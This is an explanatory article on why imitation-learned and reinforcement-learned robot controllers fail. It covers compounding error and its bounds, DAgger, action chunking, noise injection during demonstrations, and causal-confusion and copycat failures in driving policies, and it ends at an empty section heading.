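# How controllers trained by imitation and reinforcement learning fail

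## Learned controllers and what counts as a failure

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into commands for its motors. Engineers traditionally derived controllers from equations that describe the machine. A learned controller, which roboticists also call a policy, is a neural network trained either on recordings of someone doing the task well or on the machine's own attempts, each scored with a number.

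### A car that keeps its lane

Take a car that has to stay in its lane using one camera behind the windscreen. At any moment the car has a state, x. On a straight road at a fixed speed v, two numbers cover most of it: the distance d between the car and the centre of the lane, and the angle ψ between the car's heading and the lane. The policy π produces an action u, here the steering. Physics, which we can write as a function f, then produces the next state:

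state x → action u = π(x) → next state f(x, u) → and so on.

If we treat the car as a point that follows its steering exactly, f is short enough to write out. Let u be the curvature of the car's path (one divided by the turning radius) and Δt the time between two commands. For small angles,

new d = d + v·Δt·ψ

new ψ = ψ + v·Δt·u

Steering changes the heading, which changes the distance from the centre and therefore the next camera image, from which the policy computes the next steering command. This is a closed loop, because each action changes the next observation. A network that labels photographs has no such loop, since its label for one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a basic difference between perception and control.

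The short formula omits random disturbances, such as gusts and potholes. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) includes them by giving f a third input, w. The policy also receives a camera image o rather than x itself, so strictly we should write u = π(o). A single image may not show something that matters, such as whether the car is already drifting sideways. The usual remedies are to feed in several consecutive images or to use a network with memory.

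A run from a starting condition to success, failure or time-out is called a rollout or episode. Its horizon is the number of time steps it contains. At 30 commands a second, a ten-minute drive has a horizon of 18,000.

### Copying a driver, or trial and error

Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, built almost exactly this car at the chip company NVIDIA. They recorded about 72 hours of people driving, kept the frames in which the driver was staying in a lane, and paired each image with the curvature the driver was steering at that moment. They then adjusted the network's 250,000 or so parameters to make the average of

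(π(oᵢ) − uᵢ)²

as small as possible, where oᵢ is a recorded image and uᵢ the steering that went with it. They also added artificially shifted and rotated images, labelled with steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. This is behaviour cloning: plain supervised learning on pairs of observation and expert action. Nothing in the formula refers to lanes or ditches. It rewards agreement with the recorded steering, one image at a time.

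Reinforcement learning needs no expert. The designer chooses a reward, a number that the learner receives at every step, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make the expected total as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes early rewards count for more than late ones. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) tried this on a real two-seater electric car and a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the total roughly measured how far the car got before a human had to step in. During training, random noise added to the actions made the car try variations, and the algorithm shifted the policy towards those that received more reward. The better of the two versions, which used a compressed form of the camera image, drove the whole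 route without an intervention after 11 training episodes and about 15 minutes. A policy that only drove straight needed 11 interventions.

Lane-keeping studies almost always base the reward on the distance from the centre line, according to *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). Kendall and colleagues avoided this, arguing that a hand-made reward limits the system to its designer's intuition.

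### Practice in simulation

Learning by trial and error is tolerable on a private road at 10 km/h, the speed limit Kendall and colleagues set for their car, but it's a bad idea on a motorway. It is also slow. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) point out in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* that reinforcement learning often needs hundreds of thousands or millions of samples, which could take thousands of hours to collect on physical hardware. Researchers therefore do much of the training in a simulator, a program that approximates both the physics f and the sensor readings. Current simulators can run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, and a simulated crash damages no hardware.

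*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, which is the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's scores in the two, |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|. The reality gap never closes completely because no simulator gets the physics exactly right, but the performance gap can become small if the policy is robust to the differences.

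Domain randomisation trains for that tolerance by having the policy practise in many variants of a simulator. For the lane-keeping car, the designer might vary the grip of the tyres, the delay between command and wheel, the height of the camera and the position of the sun, in the hope that the real road will look like one more variant. Tobin and colleagues tested the idea on a vision task by training a network to locate objects on a table, using crude simulated pictures with random textures, lights and camera positions. Its error averaged about 1.5 cm on photographs of a real table, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation, so the transfer worked but with some loss of accuracy. As *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes it, the policy is trained for the best *average* score over the variants, which means it can score well overall and still do terribly in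 one of them.

### Larger models and present uses

The newest large policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models, which still act as π in the same loop. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers start from a network already trained on images and text from the web, then continue training it on robot data until it outputs actions. The resulting model takes camera images, a written instruction and usually the positions of the robot's own joints. In most recent models for robot arms, it returns a "chunk" of several future actions at once. RT-2, the first VLA model, output robot actions as text tokens, while later ones often generate continuous movements directly. Most recent VLA models have 3 to 7 billion parameters, more than ten thousand times as many as NVIDIA's lane keeper.

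Such controllers now work in warehouses and factories. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the robotics company Nomagic's claim that a VLA model running in live warehouses halved the human interventions its robots caused. *Bringing physical AI to the factory floor* (instrumentation.co.za, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid, developed with reinforcement learning in simulation, that moved containers in a Siemens factory with a pick-and-place success rate above 90%. The logistics firm GXO and the robot maker Apptronik aim to deploy up to 1,000 AI-powered humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

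### Wrong outputs, failed rollouts, violated specifications

When someone reports that a controller "failed", it pays to ask what exactly happened.

A *wrong output* is an action that differs too much from the right one on a single observation. Engineers look for wrong outputs with open-loop evaluation, in which they feed recorded images to the network and compare its steering with the human driver's. An attacker can also cause a wrong output by slightly altering an image, which is then called an adversarial example. A *failed rollout* is a complete run that ends badly, such as in a crash or a time-out. Finding failed rollouts requires closed-loop evaluation, which *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) describes as giving the model control of a real or simulated car. A *violated specification* is a breach of an exact statement of what the controller must always or never do. For the lane-keeping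 car, we might require |d| ≤ 1 metre at every step; one metre is the limit at which Bojarski and colleagues' simulator triggered a virtual human intervention.

The two equations above show that errors of the same size can be harmless or cause a crash, depending on whether they cancel out. Suppose the car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a straight road, with 30 commands a second, and every command is off by a curvature of 0.002 per metre, as if the road were a bend with a radius of 500 metres. If the errors repeat in the order left, right, right, left, the car sways by less than a millimetre, and nobody on board would notice that every output is wrong. If the errors are all to the left, the car is a metre off centre after about 1.6 seconds. The mean squared error, which behaviour cloning minimises, is the same in both cases.

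Conversely, a single wrong output can cause a crash. Suppose a slower policy issues one command every half second, and all its commands are perfect except one, which steers into a 50-metre bend that isn't there. By the next command, the car has moved a metre sideways and points about 11 degrees away from the direction of the road. If there is a barrier at that spot, the car hits it.

Experimental results match the arithmetic. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 driving models in a simulated town and compared their steering errors on recorded data with how well they drove. Among the better half of the models, tested in a town and weather they had not trained on, the correlation between mean squared steering error and success rate was only 0.39 in magnitude. Two of the models had about the same prediction error, but one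 completed most of its trials and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. The gap persists in newer models. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested four current driving models whose plans for turns succeeded in 86 to 95% of cases when judged one recorded moment at a time. When the same models had to drive through turns in photorealistic simulators, they passed between 9 and 68%, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the rule for passing was more lenient.

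Failing a rollout is also different from violating a specification. A car that swings 1.2 metres off centre, recovers and arrives has completed its rollout but broken the one-metre rule. If it instead stops in the middle of its lane until time runs out, the rollout fails even though the car kept to the rule. Test designers have to decide which behaviours count as failures. Gao and colleagues count a stalled car as a failure, but a car that runs a red light during the turn can still pass, because they set out to measure turning, not obedience to traffic law. For four-legged robots, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, give falls and collisions of the robot's base as their examples of failure, so a robot that stayed upright but walked in the wrong direction would not count.

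A specification also has to define how strictly the system must meet it. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that the system always satisfies, constraints that it satisfies with at least a stated probability, and constraints that training only encourages. A reward that subtracts points for distance from the centre line only encourages the car to stay near it. Even a constraint with a stated probability can be weaker than it seems. If the car stays within one metre of the line with probability 0.999 at each step, a ten-minute drive of 18,000 steps may still contain 18 steps outside the limit on average.

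### Average and worst case

Both J(π) and the success rate, the share of test rollouts in which the car completed its task, are averages over starting conditions and disturbances. Worst-case performance is the lowest score that any permitted combination of start and disturbance can produce. For example, one policy might usually stay within 10 cm of the centre but swing out by two metres when a certain shadow falls across the road, while another constantly wobbles by 40 cm but never does worse. Although the first policy has the better average, most people would rather ride in a car driven by the second.

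Bojarski and colleagues reported that their car steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical local drive, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. In their simulator, they counted each intervention as six seconds without self-steering, so a score of 98% would mean one intervention every five minutes. The percentage doesn't show whether the interventions were gentle corrections or near misses.

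A controller's worst case is only meaningful once the permitted conditions are specified, because every policy fails with the camera covered and ice on the road. Robust control, an older branch of control engineering, therefore sets bounds on the disturbances in advance and looks for a controller that copes with everything within them. Testing a walking robot with random pushes gives an estimate of its average behaviour under such pushes. To look for the worst case, Shi and colleagues train a second network to search for sequences of pushes, sensor errors and commands that make the robot fall, within limits informed by experience in the field.

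### When the road is not the one in the data

Both kinds of performance depend on the situations the policy encounters. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy trained on and those it encounters in use. In experiments by Codevilla and colleagues, one model trained on a single forward-facing camera succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%) in the town and a type of weather included in the training data. In a new town, in soft rain at sunset, it succeeded in 1 of 25 (4%). Another model, trained with a different measure of error, had a smaller drop, from 96% to 52%.

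A new town and bad weather are external distribution shifts. In a closed loop, the policy can also cause a shift, because its actions help determine which states come next. A cloned driver that steers slightly differently from the person it copied will eventually receive images that never appeared in the person's drives, even on the same road in the same light.

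## Compounding error in imitation learning

When a driving policy trained to copy a person receives images unlike any in that person's recorded drives, its steering becomes less reliable. A steering error then takes the car further from the centre of the lane, where the recordings are even sparser. Roboticists use the term compounding error for this process, in which small copying errors lead a policy into states that no demonstration covered, where it makes larger errors.

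In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a controller to imitate a planning program that played the platform game Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The controller sometimes ended up right against an obstacle, a position the planner never got into, and often stayed stuck there. Ross and colleagues also trained a controller to imitate a person's steering in Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. Training on more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of times the controller fell off, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

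### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon T, the number of steps. Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1 (for instance, 1 if the car is outside its lane and 0 otherwise). Let ε be the probability that the clone picks a different action from the expert, averaged over the states that the *expert* visits. Testing the clone on held-out demonstrations gives an estimate of ε.

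The square comes from asking when the clone makes its first mistake. Until then it has taken exactly the expert's actions, so it is in a state that the expert could also have reached, and ε applies. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is therefore at most Tε. After the mistake, the clone may be in states that the expert never visited, where we know nothing about its error rate. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds up to at most T. So

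extra cost ≤ (chance of a mistake) × (cost once it has happened) ≤ Tε × T = T²ε.

A clone that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001) on a task of T = 100 steps would have an expected extra cost of Tε = 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened. With compounding, the cost can reach T²ε = 10, a hundred times as much. It reaches 10 only if all the mistakes fall on the first step, so that the clone goes wrong there in 10% of runs and never recovers. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the run and the clone still never recovers, the cost is about 5.

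Doubling the horizon quadruples the bound. Once Tε reaches 1, the bound is no better than assuming that the controller makes a mistake at every step. For the ten-minute drive of 18,000 steps, that happens at an error rate of one in 18,000.

T²ε is an upper bound, and the error on many tasks stays far below it. But Ross and colleagues point out that error grows quadratically on some tasks. In an example they credit to Matti Kääriäinen, a program predicts a sequence and uses each output as the input for the next prediction. His formula, with our numbers, gives 4.7 mistakes on average instead of 0.1. The growth depends on whether the clone recovers from its mistakes. If it tends to return to familiar states by itself, its total error stays close to Tε.

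### DAgger: asking the expert about the clone's own mistakes

Ross and Bagnell proposed two remedies, both of which hand control from the expert to the learned policy gradually, over several rounds of training. One needs a separate policy for every time step, which is hopeless for long tasks. The other, called SMILe, produces a random mixture of policies, some of them worse than others. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and colleagues introduced afterwards, ends with a single ordinary policy. It works like this:

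1. Record the expert doing the task and clone a first policy from the recordings.
2. Let the newest policy control the system, and save the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

After several rounds, the algorithm returns the policy that does best in validation. In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions in step 2 so a poor first policy doesn't fill the dataset with states that a better one would never reach.

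The gain comes from measuring the error rate on the states that the *clone* visits. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine handing the run over to the clone one step at a time, with the expert finishing the rest. Each extra step in the clone's hands adds at most u times the chance that it disagrees with the expert there. Over T steps this comes to

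extra cost ≤ u·T·ε,

where ε is now the error rate on the clone's own states. If the expert can undo any mistake at a cost of at most 3, our example gives 0.3 instead of 10. If a mistake is beyond repair (the car has gone over a cliff), u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again.

A low error rate on the clone's own states is hard to achieve because those states change whenever the policy does. Training each new policy on all the data collected so far solves this. Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies has an error rate on its own states almost as low as the best single policy could reach on all the states collected. The guarantee is useful only if some policy can fit the expert's answers well.

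In practice, DAgger needed far fewer rounds. In Super Tux Kart, it produced a policy that never fell off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each, while SMILe still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger travelled about 3,000 units on average, in stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long, before Mario died, ran out of time or finished. It learned to get unstuck from obstacles because the early policies got stuck there and the expert supplied the actions needed to get free.

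The method needs an expert who stays available throughout training. Twenty laps at five commands a second take only a little over an hour of a person's steering, but the Mario experiment used 100,000 labelled moments. That was practical because the expert was a program with access to the game's internal state. The risk is harder to avoid, because in step 2 a half-trained policy is in control and the method needs to collect its mistakes. The game puts a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, but nothing would do the same for a real car that went off a mountain road.

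### When the horizon drops out

The quadratic bound made plain behaviour cloning look fundamentally inferior to interactive methods such as DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of the gap came from the analysis. They study behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, or log-loss. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, and training minimises the sum of

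log(1 / probability assigned to the expert's action)

over all recorded steps. Language models train on the same loss. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same state, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from (a measure of its flexibility), and R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The bound shrinks with more demonstrations, but a longer task does not change it because T does not appear in it.

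The proof treats a whole run as one unit. Let D be the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run. The extra cost is at most R × D. D is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control, because the two runs are identical up to the first disagreement. The bound therefore doesn't depend on what the clone does in unfamiliar states. The older argument estimated D by adding up the errors of T separate steps. Log-loss training reduces D directly, in proportion to 1/n, regardless of run length.

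This result requires the policy to use the same parameters at every step, because quadratic growth returns with a separate policy for each step. It also requires the set of policies to contain the expert, an assumption called realisability. If a task gives a reward of up to 1 at every step, then R = T and the reward lost relative to the expert grows linearly, as it does with DAgger in favourable cases. If the expert's actions are partly random, learning is slower, and the error shrinks like 1/√n in the worst case.

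That last condition probably explains why the kart kept falling. Its policy was a linear function of the colours in a 25 by 19 pixel image, and probably no such function reproduces a human driver exactly. Foster and colleagues say that interactive methods likely do help in practice, for reasons that the standard assumptions are too coarse to capture.

They also ran experiments with tasks of different lengths. For Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider, they cloned an expert trained by reinforcement learning. With the total reward scaled to the same range, the gap between clone and expert did not grow as the task got longer, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly.

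### Continuous actions

All of these bounds count disagreements, which makes sense for discrete actions such as game buttons or words. But a steering angle is a real number, so a network's output of 0.0201 counts as a disagreement if the driver chose 0.0200. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates the problem with a learner that sees n exact samples of an unknown function that never changes too steeply. The learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n, but in the worst case its predictions will essentially never be exact. Ross and Bagnell's ε is then 1, which makes their bound uninformative. Rounding the actions to a finite set makes exact agreement possible again, but introduces a rounding error that can grow.

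A continuous policy is therefore always slightly wrong, and the outcome depends on what the closed loop does with the error. Let e(t) be the distance from the expert's path after t steps. Suppose each step multiplies the existing distance by a and adds a fresh copying error of 0.001:

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 0.001, with e(0) = 0.

The policy copies the expert equally well in both cases, but after 100 steps the distance is about 0.01 with a = 0.9 and about 138 with a = 1.1.

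Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a > 1 can occur even in systems that are stable by a very demanding standard, not just in unstable machines such as a robot balancing on one wheel. In their set-up, an expert controls a system with continuous states and actions, always acting the same way in the same state. The learner is given n recordings of T steps each, but not the physics f, and it can't try out actions or query the expert further. The paper compares how far the learner's actions are from the expert's on the states the expert visits with how much worse the learner does when it is in control.

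Stability here means that disturbances die out exponentially. A disturbance of size s has an effect of at most C·ρᵏ·s after k steps, where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. With C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, less than 1% of the disturbance remains after 44 steps. This must hold both when the expert is in control and when the system runs without feedback (open-loop stability).

The theorem applies to what Simchowitz and colleagues call simple policies, in which the action depends only on the current state and changes smoothly with it, and any randomness is the same in every state. They construct a family of stable systems in which the copying error on the expert's states can be made small. But for every method that returns a simple policy, there is at least one system in the family where the error in use over T steps is larger than the copying error by a factor of order 1.05ᵀ, up to a ceiling that depends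 on how smooth the policy is. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200.

The result applies however the method arrives at its policy, so it covers both behaviour cloning and reinforcement learning from recordings alone, even if the learner knows the cost function.

### Two systems with the same demonstrations

The proof centers on two systems that look identical in the demonstrations but need opposite corrections. We set the free parameter in the construction to 0.4 to keep the numbers easy to follow. The state has two coordinates, p and q, and the policy chooses two actions, u₁ and u₂.

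System A: new p = 1.4p + 0.6q + u₁, and new q = −0.6p + 0.2q + u₂

System B: new p = −0.9p + 0.6q + u₁, and new q = 0.2q + u₂

With both actions at zero, either system settles to p = q = 0. The expert in A sets u₁ = −1.4p − 0.6q and u₂ = 0.6p. The expert in B sets u₁ = 0.9p − 0.6q and u₂ = 0. Both experts bring p to zero in a single step and shrink q to a fifth of its value.

Now suppose that all the demonstrations near this point start with p = 0. The expert keeps p at zero, so every recording shows u₁ = −0.6q and u₂ = 0, whichever system it comes from. The learner can copy that, but it has to make up its own response to p. Call it a·p. Then

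new p = (1.4 + a)p in system A, and new p = (−0.9 + a)p in system B.

The two multipliers are always 2.3 apart, so they can't both lie between −1 and 1. The best compromise, a = −0.25, gives 1.15 and −1.15. An initial error of 0.001 in p grows to more than 1 after 50 steps in both systems, and any other a makes the error grow faster in one of them.

Errors can compound in a stable system because the copied behaviour removes what kept it stable. In system A, p would grow by itself, but its link with q holds it back. The action −0.6q cancels that link. The expert stays stable because it also corrects p directly, but the demonstrations never show that correction. Doing nothing would be safe, but it wouldn't match what the expert did in the states the learner has seen.

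The complete construction adds a second region of the state space, where half of the runs start. The expert follows a curved function there, which no learner can learn exactly from a finite number of samples. The remaining error enters p on the next step, and the mechanism above multiplies it. Smoothness matters because a smooth policy is almost linear close to p = q = 0. It also matters that the learner doesn't know the physics, since a learner that knew it was in system A could rule out policies that make A unstable.

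Simchowitz and colleagues also built the system in simulation and trained networks on it. As training progressed, the error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policies performed worse when run. Random actions and zero actions led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but to smaller errors than any of them over longer runs.

This result describes the worst case, in a system designed to produce it. In Foster and colleagues' Walker2d experiment, which also had continuous actions, the clone did not get worse with longer runs, so exponential error growth is not the normal outcome for a cloned robot. But the theorem shows that a small error on demonstrations does not rule it out, even if the machine is stable and the expert is good.

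### What escapes the result

Demonstrations that are spread out enough avoid the problem. A few recordings with p away from zero would show whether the expert responds with −1.4p or 0.9p. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states cover every direction around its usual path smoothly enough, the error of ordinary behaviour cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. This holds even for systems that are unstable without feedback, as long as the expert stabilises them. Skilled experts tend not to supply such data, because they hardly ever leave the path.

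Policies that aren't simple can also avoid compounding error. In our example, a policy could alternate between −1.4p and 0.9p. In each system, one of these actions brings p to zero, so p gets there within two steps, after at most one jump to 2.3 times its size. Simchowitz and colleagues describe this trick for a one-dimensional version of the problem, along with variants that choose the sign at random, switch it abruptly depending on the size of the error, or work out the physics from the last few steps. These tricks work against this construction, but nobody has shown that they work in general.

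Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if a system is unstable without feedback and its state has enough dimensions, error grows on the order of 2ᵀ, up to a ceiling, for every method and every kind of policy that learns only from the expert's recordings. Avoiding this growth requires different data or more information.

### Action chunking

Like most VLA models for robot arms, many smaller robot policies output actions in chunks. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason this helps that is unrelated to planning ahead. While the robot carries out a chunk, the policy doesn't respond to the state, so it can't amplify its own errors. If the system is open-loop stable, earlier errors fade during the chunk.

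An action chunk must be long enough for errors to shrink before it ends. In system A without control, an error in p first grows to about 1.7 times its original size and takes 20 steps to shrink to 0.18 times that size. Zhang and colleagues prove that beyond a certain chunk length, which grows only logarithmically with the constants describing the system, the error in use is at most a constant multiple of the error on demonstrations, whatever the horizon. They assume that the learned policy would stabilise the physics it implicitly predicts when it plans a chunk, and they leave open how best to ensure this.

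The experiments used a simulated robot arm that had to hang up a tool, which is a difficult task. The policies received the exact state instead of camera images and copied a deterministic expert, which rules out most other explanations for the benefit of chunks. With 100 demonstrations, executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply. Predicting many actions but executing only the first did not have the same effect.

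Chunking fails if the system is not open-loop stable. The arm was stable because its policy chose target positions, and a fast conventional controller moved the arm to them and corrected deviations on the way. Zhang and colleagues found that chunking severely hurt performance on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner without such a controller. The lane-keeping car isn't open-loop stable either. If its heading is slightly off and the policy stops responding, the car moves steadily further from the centre of the lane. Long chunks also delay the reaction to anything unexpected, such as an object that slips.

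### Adding noise while the expert is in control

For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues instead change the data by adding a small random disturbance to each of the expert's actions during the demonstration, before the machine carries it out. The recording keeps the action the expert intended. The disturbances push the machine off its usual path, and the expert's next actions show how to get back. In the example with two systems, noise in u₁ would make p nonzero, and the expert's response would reveal which system it is. NVIDIA's artificially shifted camera images, with steering labels that led back to the lane, served a similar purpose.

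Purely random noise is enough because it enters the system through the actions, just as the policy's errors do. Noise therefore pushes the state furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so those directions receive the most examples. Zhang and colleagues prove that if noise is added to half of the demonstrations, the policy's error in use is at most proportional to T/σ² times its error on this mixed data, where T is the horizon and σ is the size of the noise. The bound grows linearly with the horizon instead of exponentially, and larger noise improves it, up to a limit that depends on how smooth the system and the policies are.

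On HalfCheetah, cloning with strong enough noise did about as well as DAgger and DART. DART is an older method that adjusts the noise to the learned policy's errors over several rounds. On a simulated humanoid, noise was more reliable, partly because DAgger collected data from poor early policies. Adding noise also requires only one round of data collection, and the expert never hands control to a partially trained policy.

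When Zhang and colleagues recorded the disturbed actions instead of the intended ones, the results on HalfCheetah were catastrophic. Using only noisy demonstrations causes a subtler problem. The noise shifts the average path, so the demonstrations never cover enough of the undisturbed one, and an error can remain no matter how much data there is. On HalfCheetah, the exact proportion of noisy demonstrations made little difference once there were enough of them.

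The method also requires an expert who can recover from the disturbances. The proof assumes that both the expert and the physics respond smoothly, which is not strictly true of some controllers. Zhang and colleagues add that random noise may be undesirable for highly dexterous robots.

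## Policies that learn the wrong rule from good data

A policy can also go wrong when its training data contain no mistakes and cover the task well. As in the example with two systems, the data may not determine the right response, this time because two features of the input always change together. Several rules then fit the data, and the training loss does not distinguish the rule the designer intended from the others.

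In imitation learning, a policy can learn to rely on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it, which is called causal confusion. A causally confused driving policy usually drives badly, even on the roads it trained on, because its own actions change the cue. In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward during training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Such a policy does well until something in its environment changes, after which it still acts skilfully but pursues the wrong goal.

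### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake when the light is on. An identical network that can't see the dashboard has to watch the road instead, and drives well.

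A made-up example shows why training can favour the brake light. Suppose an hour of recordings at 10 frames a second (36,000 frames) contains 60 stretches of braking, and the light follows the pedal with a delay of one frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong on the first frame of each stretch and on the first frame after it, which makes 120 errors, or 0.33% of frames. The driver's rule was roughly "brake if something is in the way", but to apply it the network has to recognise pedestrians, cars and red lights. If it gets this wrong on 1% of frames, the brake light gives the lower training error. The brake light also gives the lower error on held-out recordings, because it comes on when the driver brakes there too.

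On the road, the policy never brakes, because it brakes only if the light is on, and the light comes on only after it brakes.

Statistics on the recordings may not reveal the problem either. De Haan and colleagues tested this in MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They added the expert's previous action to the inputs, as a stand-in for the brake light. The previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the expert's next action, while the two inputs that determined the next action carried 0.38 and 0.71 bits. A standard method for finding causes measures how much information each input adds once we know the previous state and action. All three added almost nothing (0.01 to 0.03 bits), because the car's present state follows from its previous state and action.

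The team then compared policies with and without access to the previous action on MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the Atari games, a small number in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. All the networks had the same design, trained on the same demonstrations, and reached almost zero error on held-out data. But the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to score as well as the others or never did. In Pong, including the previous action reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but also reduced the game score.

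### The car that stays stopped

A speedometer can mislead a policy much as a brake light can. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained driving policies in CARLA, a simulator of towns with traffic and pedestrians. Each policy received one camera image, an instruction such as "turn left at the next junction", and the car's speed, which a single image doesn't show.

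A car waiting at a red light produces many frames with zero speed and no acceleration, and only a few in which it sets off. The rule "if the car is standing still, stay still" is therefore almost always right in the data. A policy that learns this rule may not start again after stopping at a light or behind another car. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They counted a failure as inertia if, when time ran out, the car had been standing still for at least eight seconds with no throttle applied.

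The share of these failures rose as the training data grew from 2 to 100 hours. All the recordings came from one town, so the extra hours added more ordinary stops but little variety. On the empty streets of an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather, a policy trained on 10 hours completed 91% of its trips, against 55% for one trained on 100 hours. Collisions were slightly rarer with 100 hours, but the share of trips that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%. Some of these timeouts may have had causes other than inertia. In the same unfamiliar town but in familiar weather, the policy trained on 100 hours did somewhat better than the one trained on 10 (72% against 66%).

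Removing the speedometer would leave the policy without information it needs, so the researchers instead trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image as a second task. This pushed the network to learn visual cues for how fast a car should be moving, such as free road ahead or the colour of a traffic light. In the unfamiliar town and weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but hardly changed in moderate traffic (54% to 56%). Some cars still got stuck.

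### Repeating the last action

A policy that receives several consecutive images can also infer the driver's last action by comparing the last two images, and then repeat that action. In the made-up hour of driving, this rule makes the same 120 errors as the rule about the brake light, and a car that follows it never sets off from a red light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. They expect it wherever the expert's actions change slowly and the observations reveal past actions.

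Earlier driving research provides a likely example of this failure. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wang and colleagues compared two policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, only one of which received the car's recent path as input. That policy predicted held-out demonstrations better but drove only about half as far (145 against 269 in the study's distance measure). It also needed more than twice as many interventions and had nearly twice as many collisions, although both counts varied widely.

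Wen and colleagues tested directly for copying by cloning experts on six simulated robot tasks. They hid all speeds, so a policy needed at least two observations to judge movement. They then trained a separate small network to predict each action from the nine before it. If a clone merely repeats itself, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and the clones' actions were easier to predict in all six tasks. On Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the expert. Across the tasks, the clones that were most predictable compared with their experts tended to earn the least reward. One two-legged walker kept its right knee stretched when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some clones of HalfCheetah, the simulated runner, never started to move.

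Adding the second observation raised the reward in five of the six tasks, so history was not harmful in itself here. It helped because a single observation, without speeds, gave the policy too little information. But the gain was small compared with what was possible. On the two-legged walker, the reward rose from 363 to 592, while the expert earned 2,428.

To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trained the policy to prevent this. The previous action often resembles the correct next one, so removing all information about it would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the policy only has to discard information about the previous action that the next one doesn't provide. The full method, which also limits how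 much information the features can carry, raised the walker's reward to 1,296 and Hopper's from 293 to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

On Hopper, a version with only the adversary had about ten times the error of plain cloning on held-out demonstrations, but earned more than twice the reward. Choosing between them by held-out error would have meant picking the worse controller.

DAgger also works against copying, and with 1,000 expert queries it reached a reward of 2,170 on the walker. Training with the adversary requires no further expert queries, but Wen and colleagues report that it did not significantly improve policies that worked from camera images, as most driving policies do.

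### Finding the cause by intervening

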